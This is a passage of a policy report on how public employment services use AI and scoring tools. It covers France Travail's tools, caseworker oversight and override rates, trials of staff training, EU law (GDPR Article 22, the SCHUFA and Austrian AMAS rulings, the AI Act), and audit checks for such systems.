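France Travail now gives its counsellors generative AI as well as recommendations. Its tools include the writing assistant ChatFT, the candidate-finding tool MatchFT and the newer CoachFT. The agency spent nearly €15 million on AI tools for its staff in 2025, according to Boursorama's *Intelligence artificielle : France Travail réinvente le travail des conseillers* (2026). Managers also have an AI assistant for personnel questions, which France Travail presented at a 2025 event.

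JILPT reports that 56% of the agency's staff use generative AI at work and that 73% of those users see a positive effect, so about 41% of all staff see one. The agency wants ChatFT to save counsellors up to 30% of their working time, or 10.5 hours in a 35-hour week. Staff saying that a tool helps them is weak evidence that they are close to that target.

A French government survey suggests that AI use has outpaced training across the civil service. In modernisation.gouv.fr's *Perception des agents publics sur l'arrivée de l'IA au travail* (2026), 89% of respondents used AI at work and 73% said it made them more productive. Only 31% said their employer had trained them, and 55% used tools outside the official framework. People interested in AI were probably more likely to answer, so the survey may overstate the share of users. Even if the true share were much lower, the gap would be a concern,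 because a counsellor who pastes a jobseeker's file into a public chatbot may break data protection rules.

In *Le déploiement de l'intelligence artificielle dans les administrations publiques*, Letier, Mercier and colleagues (2026) examined AI in public bodies for three French government inspectorates. The first proposal in their *Liste des propositions* (2026) is to give all public employees secure general-purpose assistants, with each administration setting the rules of use. This would remove one reason for using outside tools but would not teach staff to spot wrong answers.

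MatchFT's published result is a 17% rise in the rate at which jobseekers entered training courses in six test regions, according to franceinfo's *France Travail utilise l'intelligence artificielle pour faciliter le retour à l'emploi* (2026). Crediting the tool with the rise would require knowing what happened in similar regions without it. More people on courses also doesn't necessarily mean more people in work.

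The agency is also testing generative AI for checks on jobseekers. La Quadrature du Net's *France Travail expérimente une IA générative de contrôle* (2026) published an internal document about the project. The campaign group wants the agency to withdraw the project, which could affect more than six million registered people. An error in a check may cost a jobseeker money, whereas a counsellor can correct a clumsy sentence in a draft letter before sending it.

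### Time spent correcting the software

France Travail's management says the tools let staff concentrate on human contact, according to a June 2026 news agency report in Médias24, *Chez France Travail, l'IA s'installe, pour les agents et les demandeurs d'emploi*. Unions want safeguards and fear job cuts. The union FO France Travail says in its statement *Face à l'IA et aux nouvelles technologies* (2026) that managers use automation as a pretext to demand more work at a faster pace. It wants the agency to introduce AI tools only with the agreement of the staff who will use them.

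The workload is also growing because everyone who receives France's minimum income benefit has had to register with France Travail since January 2025. In a report on the 2026 budget, the Assemblée nationale credited staff redeployment and growing use of AI with preparing the agency for its new duties, but added that it needed to keep its funding and staff.

Whether a tool saves time depends on how often staff have to correct it. LegO, the advert checker, has a stated accuracy of 82%. In a made-up example, staff take one minute to check an advert by hand and five minutes to correct a LegO error. Checking 1,000 adverts by hand takes 1,000 minutes, while correcting LegO's 180 errors takes 900, so the tool saves 100 minutes. If each correction takes six minutes, using the tool takes longer than checking by hand. This example assumes that staff notice every error, but an unlawful advert that LegO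 wrongly accepts may go online without anyone looking at it.

JILPT reports that counsellors also have to send regular feedback on LegO to specialists, and that they spend more time helping the AI than helping jobseekers. It relies on a February 2024 article from a French technology news site for this and gives no time records. The claim about time is hard to believe for a counsellor's whole week, but it could be true for the hours spent on adverts.

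### What the caseworker sees, and when

Much of the advice on oversight focuses on how people think, especially automation bias. *How Context Matters* (2025), a study of Poland's profiling algorithm, found that caseworkers' ability to supervise it also depended on policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology. An agency can change several of these without training staff.

The software can show caseworkers a category, as Sweden's first tool did, or a number. A number reveals borderline cases, but caseworkers can easily misread it as a percentage chance of finding work. The screen could instead show, for example, that about 35 of every 100 people with similar records found work within six months, provided the agency has checked that this is true. No published trial appears to have compared these displays in an employment service.

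The agency can also ask for the caseworker's own estimate before showing the prediction, as Fribourg did. This makes it possible to measure how much the prediction influences her. Rearranging the weighted average from the Fribourg study gives:

λ = (final estimate − prediction) ÷ (first estimate − prediction)

Suppose a caseworker first estimates 200 days, sees a prediction of 100 and settles on 175. Her first estimate was 100 days from the prediction and her final one is 75 days from it, so λ is 75 ÷ 100, or 0.75. If she gives an estimate only after seeing the prediction, the record shows just the 175, and nobody can tell whether the software influenced her. The calculation works badly when the first estimate is close to the prediction. If she first estimates 105, sees 100 and settles on 110, λ is 2, so an agency should leave out such cases.

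Medical researchers also ask for a person's own judgment before showing the computer's. Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, asked 32 physicians to rate the survival chances of 59 critically ill patients, then showed each physician a computed probability from one of two systems, only one of which explained its reasons. An employment service could use this design to test whether explanations help caseworkers. But asking first takes time, and staff would probably accept a single question more readily than Fribourg's long questionnaire.

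### Reasons, approvals and override rates

Requiring staff to give a written reason only when they override the software makes disagreeing more work, as it did in Poland, but the reasons are also useful evidence, as in Rambjer's study.

An agency could avoid penalizing disagreement by asking caseworkers to explain a random sample of all their decisions. The average Swedish caseworker in Rambjer's study made about 147 decisions in 2022 and overrode the software in about 20 of them. Explaining 20 random decisions would take each caseworker about as much writing as explaining every override. About three of the 20 would be overrides, or roughly 2,400 explained overrides across all 892 caseworkers.

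Sweden used a stronger restriction until 2023, requiring approval for some overrides. This may prevent some poor decisions, but if staff stop proposing such overrides, the agency cannot learn whether their decisions would have been good.

Tracking each person's override rate is a noisy way to find staff who trust the software too much or too little. A Swedish caseworker with 147 cases and a true override rate of 13.5% would, by chance alone, record a rate between about 8% and 19% in most years.

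The total override rate also doesn't show the direction of the overrides. The fifth of Swedish caseworkers who outperformed the software overrode it in 11.9% of cases and the others in 14.0%, but the two groups differed more in each direction. Supervisors should therefore look at each direction separately, over several years, and avoid setting a target for the total.

### Time and supervision

Caseworkers need time to question a recommendation. With 665 clients, a Greek caseworker would need 166 hours, or more than four working weeks, to meet each client once for 15 minutes. Spending five minutes per client checking the software's result would add another 55 hours.

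Longer meetings do not guarantee better judgement, as the German caseworkers' forecasts after 50-minute meetings showed. Extra time probably helps most when caseworkers use it to look for specific facts the model lacks. No trial appears to have tested whether staff use a prediction better when meetings are longer.

What supervisors can see also influences staff. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment in which workers made a choice, saw an AI system's suggestion and then gave a final answer. Workers who knew that a personnel evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI accepted about 14% fewer suggestions. Polish caseworkers instead felt pressure to follow the software. Showing supervisors how much staff rely on the software can push staff towards it or away from it, depending on what they think the supervisor wants.

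The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists greater accountability for decisions among the remedies researchers have proposed for automation bias. In an employment service, holding staff accountable for their reasons seems safer than judging them against the forecast, which in Fribourg may have drawn caseworkers' attention to the easiest cases.

### The Danish trial

New software might also wear staff down. In *Creating a workforce of fatigued cynics?*, Döring, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2024) tested this in a trial that introduced an algorithmic tool to support counselling for newly unemployed clients at a Danish unemployment insurance fund. Drawing on psychological theory, they preregistered the hypotheses that IT projects would make employees more cynical about change and more tired of it.

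The researchers found no evidence that the tool made staff more cynical or more tired of change. This is evidence against the idea that any new algorithm will demoralise staff, but it doesn't rule out smaller effects. Further analysis suggested that the average might hide differences between employees who had worked at the fund for different lengths of time. For example, the average change would be zero if a tool raised fatigue by 0.4 points among long-serving staff and lowered it by 0.4 among an equal number of newcomers. The researchers treat this analysis as exploratory, so another trial would need to test whether such differences exist.

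The trial also tested only one tool in one fund, a milder situation than the one French unions describe, where several tools arrive while the workload grows. It measured attitudes, and staff who feel no more cynical may still ignore the tool or follow it blindly.

### Has anyone tested the training itself?

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned employment service staff to training in using a recommendation tool. Fribourg held a training session for caseworkers but had no untrained group to compare them with.

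Comparable public services have tested decision-support tools more than staff training. *Better Together?* (2025), the full paper on the American child-protection trial by Grimon and Mills, reports that the algorithm reduced workers' tendency to investigate Black children, especially those it scored as low-risk. It also reports that the algorithm alone would have increased investigations of Hispanic and low-income households, but workers held these back. The workers had limited experience and changed jobs often, as in many public agencies. The trial randomised access to the algorithm, so it cannot show how much training contributed.

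*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) randomised training, but not among agency staff. Participants learned about AI by playing the part of a language model in training. Afterwards they scored 55.2 on a test of AI literacy, compared with 51.4 in the control group. The largest gain was in understanding data, while scores on AI ethics hardly differed. The uses of AI that participants named did not clearly differ between groups, with 10% of the trained group and 9% of the others mentioning decision support. The trial did not test how well participants handled a recommendation at work.

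The OECD says that courses with a trainer work better than courses people take alone, and advises that training should fit the job and include practice. This is sensible, but the review the OECD cites covers management training in government, so the finding may not apply to a caseworker checking a risk score.

### How to run a trial of training

The agency should assign training at random to whole offices rather than to individual caseworkers, because trained caseworkers would pass on what they learned to colleagues in the same office. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) classifies possible trials by their design. A crossover trial, in which people switch between conditions, is impractical here because training cannot be undone. Comparing staff before and after the course would not separate the effect of the course from that of the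 experience they gain by using the tool.

A stepped-wedge trial avoids both problems and suits an agency that has to train everyone eventually. Every office gets the training, in an order set by lottery. With 40 offices, ten could start each quarter, and those still waiting would serve as the comparison group.

The trial should measure staff attitudes, use of the tool and jobseekers' outcomes separately. A survey can cover attitudes. To assess how staff use the tool, the agency could test them periodically, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions as a way to detect over-reliance on AI. For example, the agency might give caseworkers practice files with deliberate mistakes, such as a job missing from someone's record, and count how many they notice. Employment records would show whether jobseekers benefited.

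A common rule of thumb gives the number needed in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect:

n = 16 × variance ÷ (smallest effect worth detecting)²

For a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*, the variance is p(1 − p). The effects in the table are made up, except for 0.7 points, which is half the employment loss that Rambjer linked to the average override rate.

| What the trial measures | Effect to detect | Number in each group |
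|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 0.3 standard deviations on a survey scale | About 180 caseworkers |
| Use of the tool | Staff notice 50% of mistakes instead of 40% | About 400 practice files |
| Jobseekers' outcomes | 55.7% find work instead of 55% | About 81,000 jobseekers |

These are minimum figures for a simple two-group trial. Answers from the same caseworker resemble each other, so the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many practice files, where *m* is the number of files per caseworker and ρ measures the resemblance. With ten files each and a ρ of 0.1, the 400 files become 760, or 76 caseworkers per group. Answers from staff in the same office also resemble each other, and a stepped-wedge trial needs further adjustments for timing.

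A medium-sized agency could therefore find out within months whether training helps staff catch mistakes. Detecting the effect on employment would take about 162,000 jobseekers, more than the 130,705 decisions in Rambjer's year of Swedish data. An agency would need several years to do that, or partners in other countries running the same trial.

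## What does the law require of these systems?

In the European Union, the two most important laws for software used by public employment services are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act. The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that computers make about people without human involvement. The AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, sets detailed duties for systems it classes as high-risk. For employment services, most of these duties start in December 2027.

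### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Cutting a jobseeker's benefit clearly meets this threshold, but delaying her first meeting by a week probably does not.

The article covers profiling, which in data protection law means any automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or economic situation. This is wider than the meaning used in employment services, so a score that ranks vacancies for the warehouse worker counts as profiling even though it does not predict how long she will be unemployed.

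An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if she gives explicit consent, or if EU or national law allows them and protects her rights. A public employment service can hardly use the first two exceptions, because it has no ordinary contract with jobseekers and someone who depends on it for support cannot easily refuse consent. It therefore needs a law that allows the decision. The person must at least be able to have a human intervene, to give her own view and to contest the result. She can also demand meaningful information about how the system works and what it means for her.

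Agencies long had a simple answer to all this. Their caseworkers made the final decision, so the decision was not solely automated.

### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the score to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA kept the details secret and argued that the bank had made the decision. On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on the score to decide about a contract with the person.

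Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), quoted the EU judges' reasoning on SCHUFA at length when it ruled on AMAS, the Austrian profiling system. The EU judges had read the word "decision" broadly, noting that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost every case. A narrower reading would also have left a gap in the law. SCHUFA would not have owed the applicant an explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank could not have given one because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

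That last argument fits employment services less well. An agency that runs its own model and employs the caseworkers can explain both the score and the decision, so the gap does not arise. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof still applied SCHUFA to such an agency, although one could argue that the ruling should not apply there. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) also treat the ruling as central to whether AMAS made automated decisions.

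### The Austrian case

The Austrian agency, the AMS, planned to make AMAS compulsory for its caseworkers from 1 January 2021. On 16 August 2020 the country's data protection authority banned the system from that date unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority objected that the law on the AMS described the agency's tasks only in general terms. It argued that a score creates new information about a person and that the law would have to mention this expressly. It also held that AMAS made automated decisions under Article 22. Internal guidelines left the final decision to caseworkers, but nobody outside the agency could enforce them, and in some cases the score alone might determine the outcome.

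The AMS appealed, and on 18 December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban. The judges pointed out that the law listed the personal data the AMS could use and tied them to its tasks. They saw no legal difference between a caseworker weighing those data and a computer doing so. In their view, Article 22 covered only decisions made without any human intervention. The authority had warned that caseworkers with little time for each meeting would routinely copy the score. The judges replied that this concerned whether the AMS prevented misuse of its system, which was not the issue before them.

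The data protection authority took the case to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, which waited for the SCHUFA ruling and gave its judgment two weeks later, on 21 December 2023. It agreed with the lower court that the AMS had a legal basis for using the data. A law has to state the agency's task clearly but need not name each kind of processing. Getting people into work was also a public interest important enough to justify using health data.

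However, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the 2020 judgment on Article 22 grounds. It held that if the score largely determined which group a jobseeker was put in, and that group affected her significantly, then calculating the score was already a decision, even if a caseworker formally had the last word. Guidelines and training might show that the score was not the only basis for the classification, but the score could still be decisive. The lower court had not established what else caseworkers took into account or how much it counted, so it had to hear the case again.

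If the new hearing established that AMAS made automated decisions, the AMS would need a legal rule that allowed them and protected jobseekers. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof saw no such rule in the law on the AMS, but left open whether one existed elsewhere.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court decided for the AMS again, in case W256 2235360-1/36E. PPC Land, a news site for the marketing industry, gives a detailed account of the judgment. The court found that caseworkers really did decide, and it relied on these safeguards:

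- Training taught caseworkers to consider facts that AMAS ignored, such as motivation, debts, housing and the details of a person's qualifications.
- A caseworker always spoke to the jobseeker before assessing her prospects, and had to record any disagreement between them.
- Caseworkers could see an explanation of each classification. They were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from it when their own assessment differed.
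- The software could not overwrite a caseworker's correction.
- The agency monitored corrections, so that it could step in if caseworkers were accepting results without thinking.
- Every regional office had a contact person who checked doubtful results, and an ombudsman who handled complaints.

The data protection authority cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendation without using their own judgement. The court found no sign that AMS caseworkers did so, given the guidelines and controls.

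By the time of the judgment, the system no longer existed. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the 2020 ban also covered storing the data, so the AMS deleted everything connected with AMAS that autumn and lost nearly all of the roughly €2.5 million invested. The agency's head, Johannes Kopf, said it would not revive the project and that one would probably use AI today instead of the old regression. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) says the judgment supports "continued use" of the tool, even though it had already been deleted. The court allowed no ordinary appeal, but Eurofound notes that the authority could still try an extraordinary one.

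### Did caseworkers really decide?

The 2025 judgment rests mainly on what the AMS told its caseworkers to do, with much less evidence of what they did. AMAS had run only as a pilot, and the deletion in 2020 probably removed the records that could have shown how often caseworkers departed from it. Finding no sign of blind copying is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

The safeguards are better than those in most of the systems described earlier. A duty to deviate is the opposite of the Polish rule, which made caseworkers justify only their disagreements, and of the Swedish one, which sent some overrides to a committee. But caseworkers may not carry out this duty when meetings are short. Monitoring corrections would have helped only if the AMS had also known how many to expect.

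An agency with good records can measure how heavily caseworkers rely on a recommendation. In Sweden in 2022, about 46% of the people for whom the software recommended a programme got one, compared with 9% of the others. That gap may not reflect strong reliance, because caseworkers could see many of the facts the model used and might have reached the same view alone. A better test is whether caseworkers' decisions jump at the cut-off for a recommendation. Rambjer found that they did not, which suggests little reliance.

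Poland's system looks closer to SCHUFA, because caseworkers rarely overrode a result that could shut someone out of nearly all programmes, although altered answers hid some of their disagreement. In Flanders, a high score automatically moves a jobseeker down the order of contact, with no human review. Article 22 covers this step only if a delay of some months significantly affects the jobseeker. No court appears to have ruled on this question.

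The Austrian authority still takes a strict view where a score plainly settles the matter. On 25 September 2025, less than four weeks after losing the AMAS case, it ruled against the credit agency KSV1870, according to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*. An energy supplier had automatically turned a customer away because of the agency's score, without anyone looking at the case.

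### Poland's constitutional ruling

In June 2018, after a complaint by the human rights commissioner, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the country's employment law was unconstitutional in letting a minister specify, by regulation, which data the agency would use for profiling. The Polish constitution requires a statute to set the rules for how public bodies collect information about people.

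The ruling concerned who had made the rules and did not decide whether the 24 questions were accurate or fair. Parliament could have written the missing details into the statute, but the government dropped profiling instead, and the system ended in 2019.

The Polish and Austrian rulings are more consistent than their results suggest. Austria's law already listed the types of personal data that the AMS could process, which was one of the main reasons the Verwaltungsgerichtshof accepted the legal basis. An agency planning a profiling tool should therefore check whether a statute lists the types of personal data it wants to use before building the model, because the question is much harder to settle afterwards.

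### Which systems are high-risk under the AI Act

The GDPR applies to any software that uses personal data. The AI Act covers only AI systems, meaning roughly software that infers its outputs from data or models instead of just following rules that people wrote. The Act would clearly cover the neural network in Sweden's first tool, but probably not Poland's fixed points. Ordinary regressions like the one behind AMAS are harder to classify. The Act also applies to developers based outside the EU that supply systems there, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

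Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count as high-risk. Several entries fit what employment services do, though none names those services.

| Use of the software | Annex III entry | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking or screening candidates for an employer | 4(a), recruitment and selection | Clear |
| Deciding who may join a support programme | 5(a), eligibility for essential public benefits and services | Probable |
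| Deciding to cut or reclaim benefit | 5(a), which also covers reducing, revoking and reclaiming benefits | Clear |
| Suggesting vacancies to a jobseeker | 4(a), which mentions targeted job advertisements | Arguable |
| Judging caseworkers' performance | 4(b), monitoring and evaluating workers | Clear, if that is the system's purpose |

The second row matters most for profiling. The Act's preamble mentions social services for people who have lost their jobs, which supports counting training and coaching as essential services. An Austrian-style rule that closes some courses to people with low scores comes close to deciding eligibility. The Flemish tool is harder to classify, because it only sets the order in which caseworkers contact people who are all entitled to help.

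A system listed in Annex III of the Act is always high-risk if it profiles people, whatever the caseworker's role. Developers of other listed systems can avoid the high-risk category by showing that the system does only a minor or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof had no doubt that AMAS met that definition, and nearly any tool that scores individual jobseekers would too.

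Good human oversight can take a system outside the ban on automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR, as it did in Austria, whereas the AI Act makes human oversight one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

### What developers and agencies must do

The Act puts heavier duties on a system's developer (the "provider") than on an agency that uses it (the "deployer"). VDAB and Arbetsförmedlingen had their own models built, so they would probably have to meet both sets of duties.

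Developers must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable training data, and write technical documentation and instructions. They must check that the system meets the requirements before it goes into use. For employment and public-service systems, they can do this check without an outside body. They must also enter the system in an EU database. The system must keep automatic logs and let the people overseeing it understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Developers must also consider automation bias, which the Act explicitly mentions and the Austrian authority warned about.

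The agency, for its part, must:

- put human oversight in the hands of people with the competence, training and authority to exercise it
- monitor the system and make sure that the data it enters are relevant
- keep the logs for at least six months
- assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use, and register its use of the system
- tell jobseekers that it uses the system in decisions about them.

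The six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for checking a profiling model. A forecast of twelve-month unemployment cannot be tested until a year has passed, and an agency that deleted its logs after six months would by then have no record of what it had recommended. The agency should set a longer retention period and justify it under data protection law.

The impact assessment overlaps with the one that the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that amended the Act, lets agencies refer to the GDPR assessment or copy parts of it. The EU's AI Office must also supply a template questionnaire. This saves work, but an assessment built from old text may miss questions that data protection officers do not usually ask, such as whether people with low scores lose access to courses.

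A person who believes that a decision based on a high-risk system has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the agency for an explanation, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The agency must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, this right does not require the score to have been decisive, so the warehouse worker could use it even if her caseworker had thought carefully about her case. A list of factors like those in Sweden's letters would probably not be enough on its own, because it explains the score and not the decision.

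The amended Act also makes it easier to look for discrimination. Data on ethnic origin and health are specially protected, which has given agencies a reason, or an excuse, not to test for unequal treatment. Developers may now process such data to find and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias. Agencies that use a system but did not develop it now have the same permission, though they are not obliged to run such tests. Agencies may not pass the data to other parties, so an outside researcher would need another legal route to them.

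### Staff knowledge

Before the amendment, the Act required every organisation using AI to ensure, as far as it could, that its staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The new Article 4 requires only "measures to support the development" of that literacy, and organisations need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The legislators said the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small firms.

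An agency could probably satisfy the new Article 4 with a short general course like the one-hour module that France's health insurance fund offers. Caseworkers who oversee a high-risk profiling tool would need more, because the separate requirement that overseers have the necessary competence and training for that particular system remains. This requirement should lead agencies to provide the tool-specific training that most of them lack, but only once the high-risk rules begin to apply.

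### When the rules start

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The legislators said that technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation 2026/1744 and took effect three days later, less than a week before the duties were due to start.

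A high-risk system already in use before the starting date can continue without meeting the new requirements as long as its design does not change significantly. For systems that public authorities use, the 2024 text sets a final deadline of 2 August 2030. If an agency introduces a profiling model in November 2027 and leaves its design alone, most of the new duties might not apply to it until August 2030, while a similar model introduced a month later would have to comply at once. Replacing a neural network with a survival model, as Arbetsförmedlingen did in 2023, would surely count as a significant change. It is less clear whether retraining the same model each year on new data would count. Agencies should ask for guidance on this, because a well-kept model needs retraining.

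In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels has mainly gained time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. The description of the changes is largely right for employment services, since the main duties survive and only their date has moved, but the weaker literacy duty is a real change. The delay also means that jobseekers must wait 16 months longer before the right to an explanation is of any practical use, although Article 22 and the rest of the GDPR apply in the meantime.

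### Rules outside the EU

The United Kingdom has no law specifically on AI and relies on general principles and existing regulators, according to *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026). A 2025 law also relaxed the UK's version of Article 22, so most fully automated decisions are now lawful with safeguards. Pannini and Benassi study call centres where software scores employees' conversations. Workers felt less negative about the scores where a manager could correct mistakes and workers could easily challenge their scores. Pannini and Benassi want UK law to require meaningful human oversight.

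Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is closer to the AI Act but binds only federal departments. It covers software that assists an official's judgement as well as software that replaces it, so a department cannot avoid the rules by saying that a person makes the final decision. Officials complete a questionnaire that assigns each system one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision. Provinces run most Canadian employment programmes, so much of the software that jobseekers encounter falls outside the directive.

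Australian social security law allows the head of the responsible department to arrange for a computer program to make decisions, and treats each one as the department head's own. This makes it clear who is responsible, and a jobseeker can seek a review as she would of any other decision. But the law does not require a person to look at the case before the decision takes effect, so a jobseeker may learn of a mistake only when her payment stops.

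## How can an agency check that its recommendations are sound?

The AI Act will require developers to check high-risk systems before anyone uses them, but an agency could meet that requirement with good paperwork and still send help to the wrong people. To check that its recommendations are sound, it needs to examine everything from the wording of the law to what happens to jobseekers. It should also write down what counts as a failure before it sees any results.

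| Check | What counts as a failure | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace each rule from law to code | A rule with no legal basis, or a legal duty missing from the code | Lawyers and programmers together |
| Check inputs and recorded outcomes | More errors than the agency's limit, or many more in one group than in others | Data staff, using original documents |
| Test forecasts on later cases | Errors larger than chance explains, overall or for one group | Analysts who did not build the model |
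| Rerun stored cases | A different result with no recorded cause | The agency's risk unit |
| Examine how staff use the software | Caseworkers miss most planted errors, or confirm recommendations within seconds | The risk unit, with supervisors |
| Measure effects on jobseekers | No gain over a comparison group, or a loss | Outside researchers |
| Review complaints | Several complaints with one cause that nobody has traced | Complaints staff and the risk unit |
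| Repeat the checks after each change | A recommendation that changed for no known reason | Developers before release, then the risk unit |

Deloitte, a consulting firm, recommended that DEWR, Australia's employment department, divide the work in a similar way. It did so after reviewing DEWR's Targeted Compliance Framework, which includes the software that suspends payments to jobseekers who appear to have missed their obligations. Deloitte's "three lines of defence" are the staff who run the system, a risk unit that decides which rules and cases need closer inspection, and independent auditors.

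### Tracing rules from law to code

Deloitte's reviewers first looked in the code for each requirement in the legislation, which reveals duties that nobody programmed. They then looked for the law behind each rule in the code, which reveals rules that have no legal basis.

The reviewers sorted 368 rules into four classes: fully met, partially met, not met, and no evidence, which was for rules they could not confirm in either the documents or the code. Only 83 rules were fully met. The reviewers warned that the sorting was partly subjective because the department had documented so little. An agency can measure this subjectivity by having two people classify the same rules separately and counting how often they agree.

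A trained model has no written rule behind each score, so an agency that uses profiling software has to trace people's decisions about which data the model uses, which outcome it predicts, where the cut-offs lie and what each category leads to. In Sweden, for example, every change of cut-off should have a dated and signed decision behind it.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide from the office that handles complaints about Australian government agencies, recommends a written verification strategy with input from lawyers, policy staff, IT specialists, programme managers and the people who deliver the service. Programmers cannot check the recommendations alone, because they may not know what a legal phrase such as "reasonable excuse" covers. The guide also suggests asking outside organisations to check rules that rest on a disputed reading of the law, which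 is possible only if the agency writes its rules in plain language.

### Checking the data and the forecasts

An agency can check its inputs by comparing a random sample of records with employment contracts, certificates or the jobseeker's own account. The Ombudsman's guide warns about fields that software fills in from older records, because an outdated fact can enter a decision without any officer examining it. Recorded outcomes need the same check, because testing recommendations against faulty outcomes gives misleading results, as the jobs missing from Swedish records showed.

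The agency then tests the model on people who registered after the period covered by the training data. Suppose that it wants to know whether the model wrongly flags immigrants more often than natives. It takes 400 people from each group who found work in time, and finds that the model had flagged 30% of the immigrants and 20% of the natives. The margin of error for the difference, at the usual 95% level, is:

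1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 400 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.06

The gap is therefore 10 percentage points, give or take 6, and the true gap probably lies between 4 and 16 points.

| People per group who found work | Measured gap | Margin of error | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10 points | ±6 points | 4 to 16 points |
| 50 | 10 points | ±17 points | −7 to 27 points |

An agency that tests 50 people per group and finds no significant difference has learned very little, because that result is compatible with a large gap, no gap, or a small gap in the other direction. If the true rates were 30% and 20%, a test of that size would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in five, compared with about nine times in ten with 400 people per group.

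These samples include only people who found work, so the agency needs 800 registrations per group if half of all jobseekers find work in time. For small groups, it may have to combine several years of data. Testing many groups also causes false alarms, since about one in 20 groups with no real gap will appear to have one. When the agency finds a gap, it should also check calibration, because even accurate scores can produce unequal false-positive rates.

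When software selects cases for inspection, the agency also needs outcomes for people the software did not select. UWV, the Dutch agency that pays unemployment benefit and helps people find work, uses a risk scan to look for claimants who may have lost their jobs through their own fault. The scan supplies 70% of the files that staff investigate, and the other 30% are chosen at random. Investigators do not know which files came from the scan, so they cannot look harder at those. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's annual report *Verantwoordingsonderzoek ministerie van SZW*, investigators found such cases in 17% of the scan's files and 5.5% of the random ones.

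At those rates, 1,000 files contain about 119 cases from the scan and 17 from the random draw, or 136 in total. If the scan selected all 1,000 files, they would contain at most 170 cases. UWV finds up to 34 fewer cases per 1,000 files by including the random draw, but without it the agency could not tell whether the scan did better than chance.

### Rerunning stored cases

An agency can rerun a case only if it has stored the case's inputs, the model version, the cut-off and the recommendation. If the software sometimes switches recommendations at random, as Sweden's did near the boundaries, the log must also record the random draw. Rambjer reproduced 99.8% of the Swedish recommendations from the scores and cut-offs, which leaves roughly 260 of the 130,705 unexplained. That is a good result, but an agency should still find out what happened in those cases.

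Some tools give different answers for the same case. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reports that private recruitment software gave identical CVs different scores. An agency with such a tool should run each case several times and count how often the recommendation changes.

A random sample of stored cases can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one case in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of missing it. Testers therefore also need invented cases that test the limits of the rules, such as a jobseeker who turns 25 on the day of her assessment, or one who reports a new job an hour after the software suspends his payment. The Ombudsman's guide suggests asking people outside the agency to write some of these cases, which makes sense because support organisations see awkward cases that programmers may not imagine.

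Reruns test only consistency. A wrong rule will produce the same wrong answer every time.

### Caseworkers and jobseekers

The agency can compare how often staff override recommendations, their reasons for doing so, and how long they spend on each one. If a caseworker confirms 40 recommendations in ten minutes, she is probably not checking them. A low override rate is harder to interpret, because the software may have been right or the caseworker may not have checked.

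The agency can test whether human oversight works by planting practice files with deliberate mistakes, like those in the proposed trial of training, in the normal workload. It must remove the files before they affect any statistics or real places on courses, and it should tell staff that such tests take place. Three files are too few to judge one caseworker, but results for a whole office can show whether oversight works there.

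The Ombudsman's guide also recommends that the system record the decision-maker's reasoning wherever the law leaves room for judgement. The logs should show whether the person who made each decision had the authority to make it.

A model can pass all the checks described so far and still fail to help jobseekers, for example if it accurately picks out people for a course that does not work. An agency can measure the effect on jobseekers by allocating scarce places by lottery, as Kentucky did, by comparing people just above and just below a cut-off, or by using the chance assignment of jobseekers to caseworkers. A small agency may have too few jobseekers to tell whether the software helps, but it can still look for large effects, including harmful ones.

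### Complaints and changes

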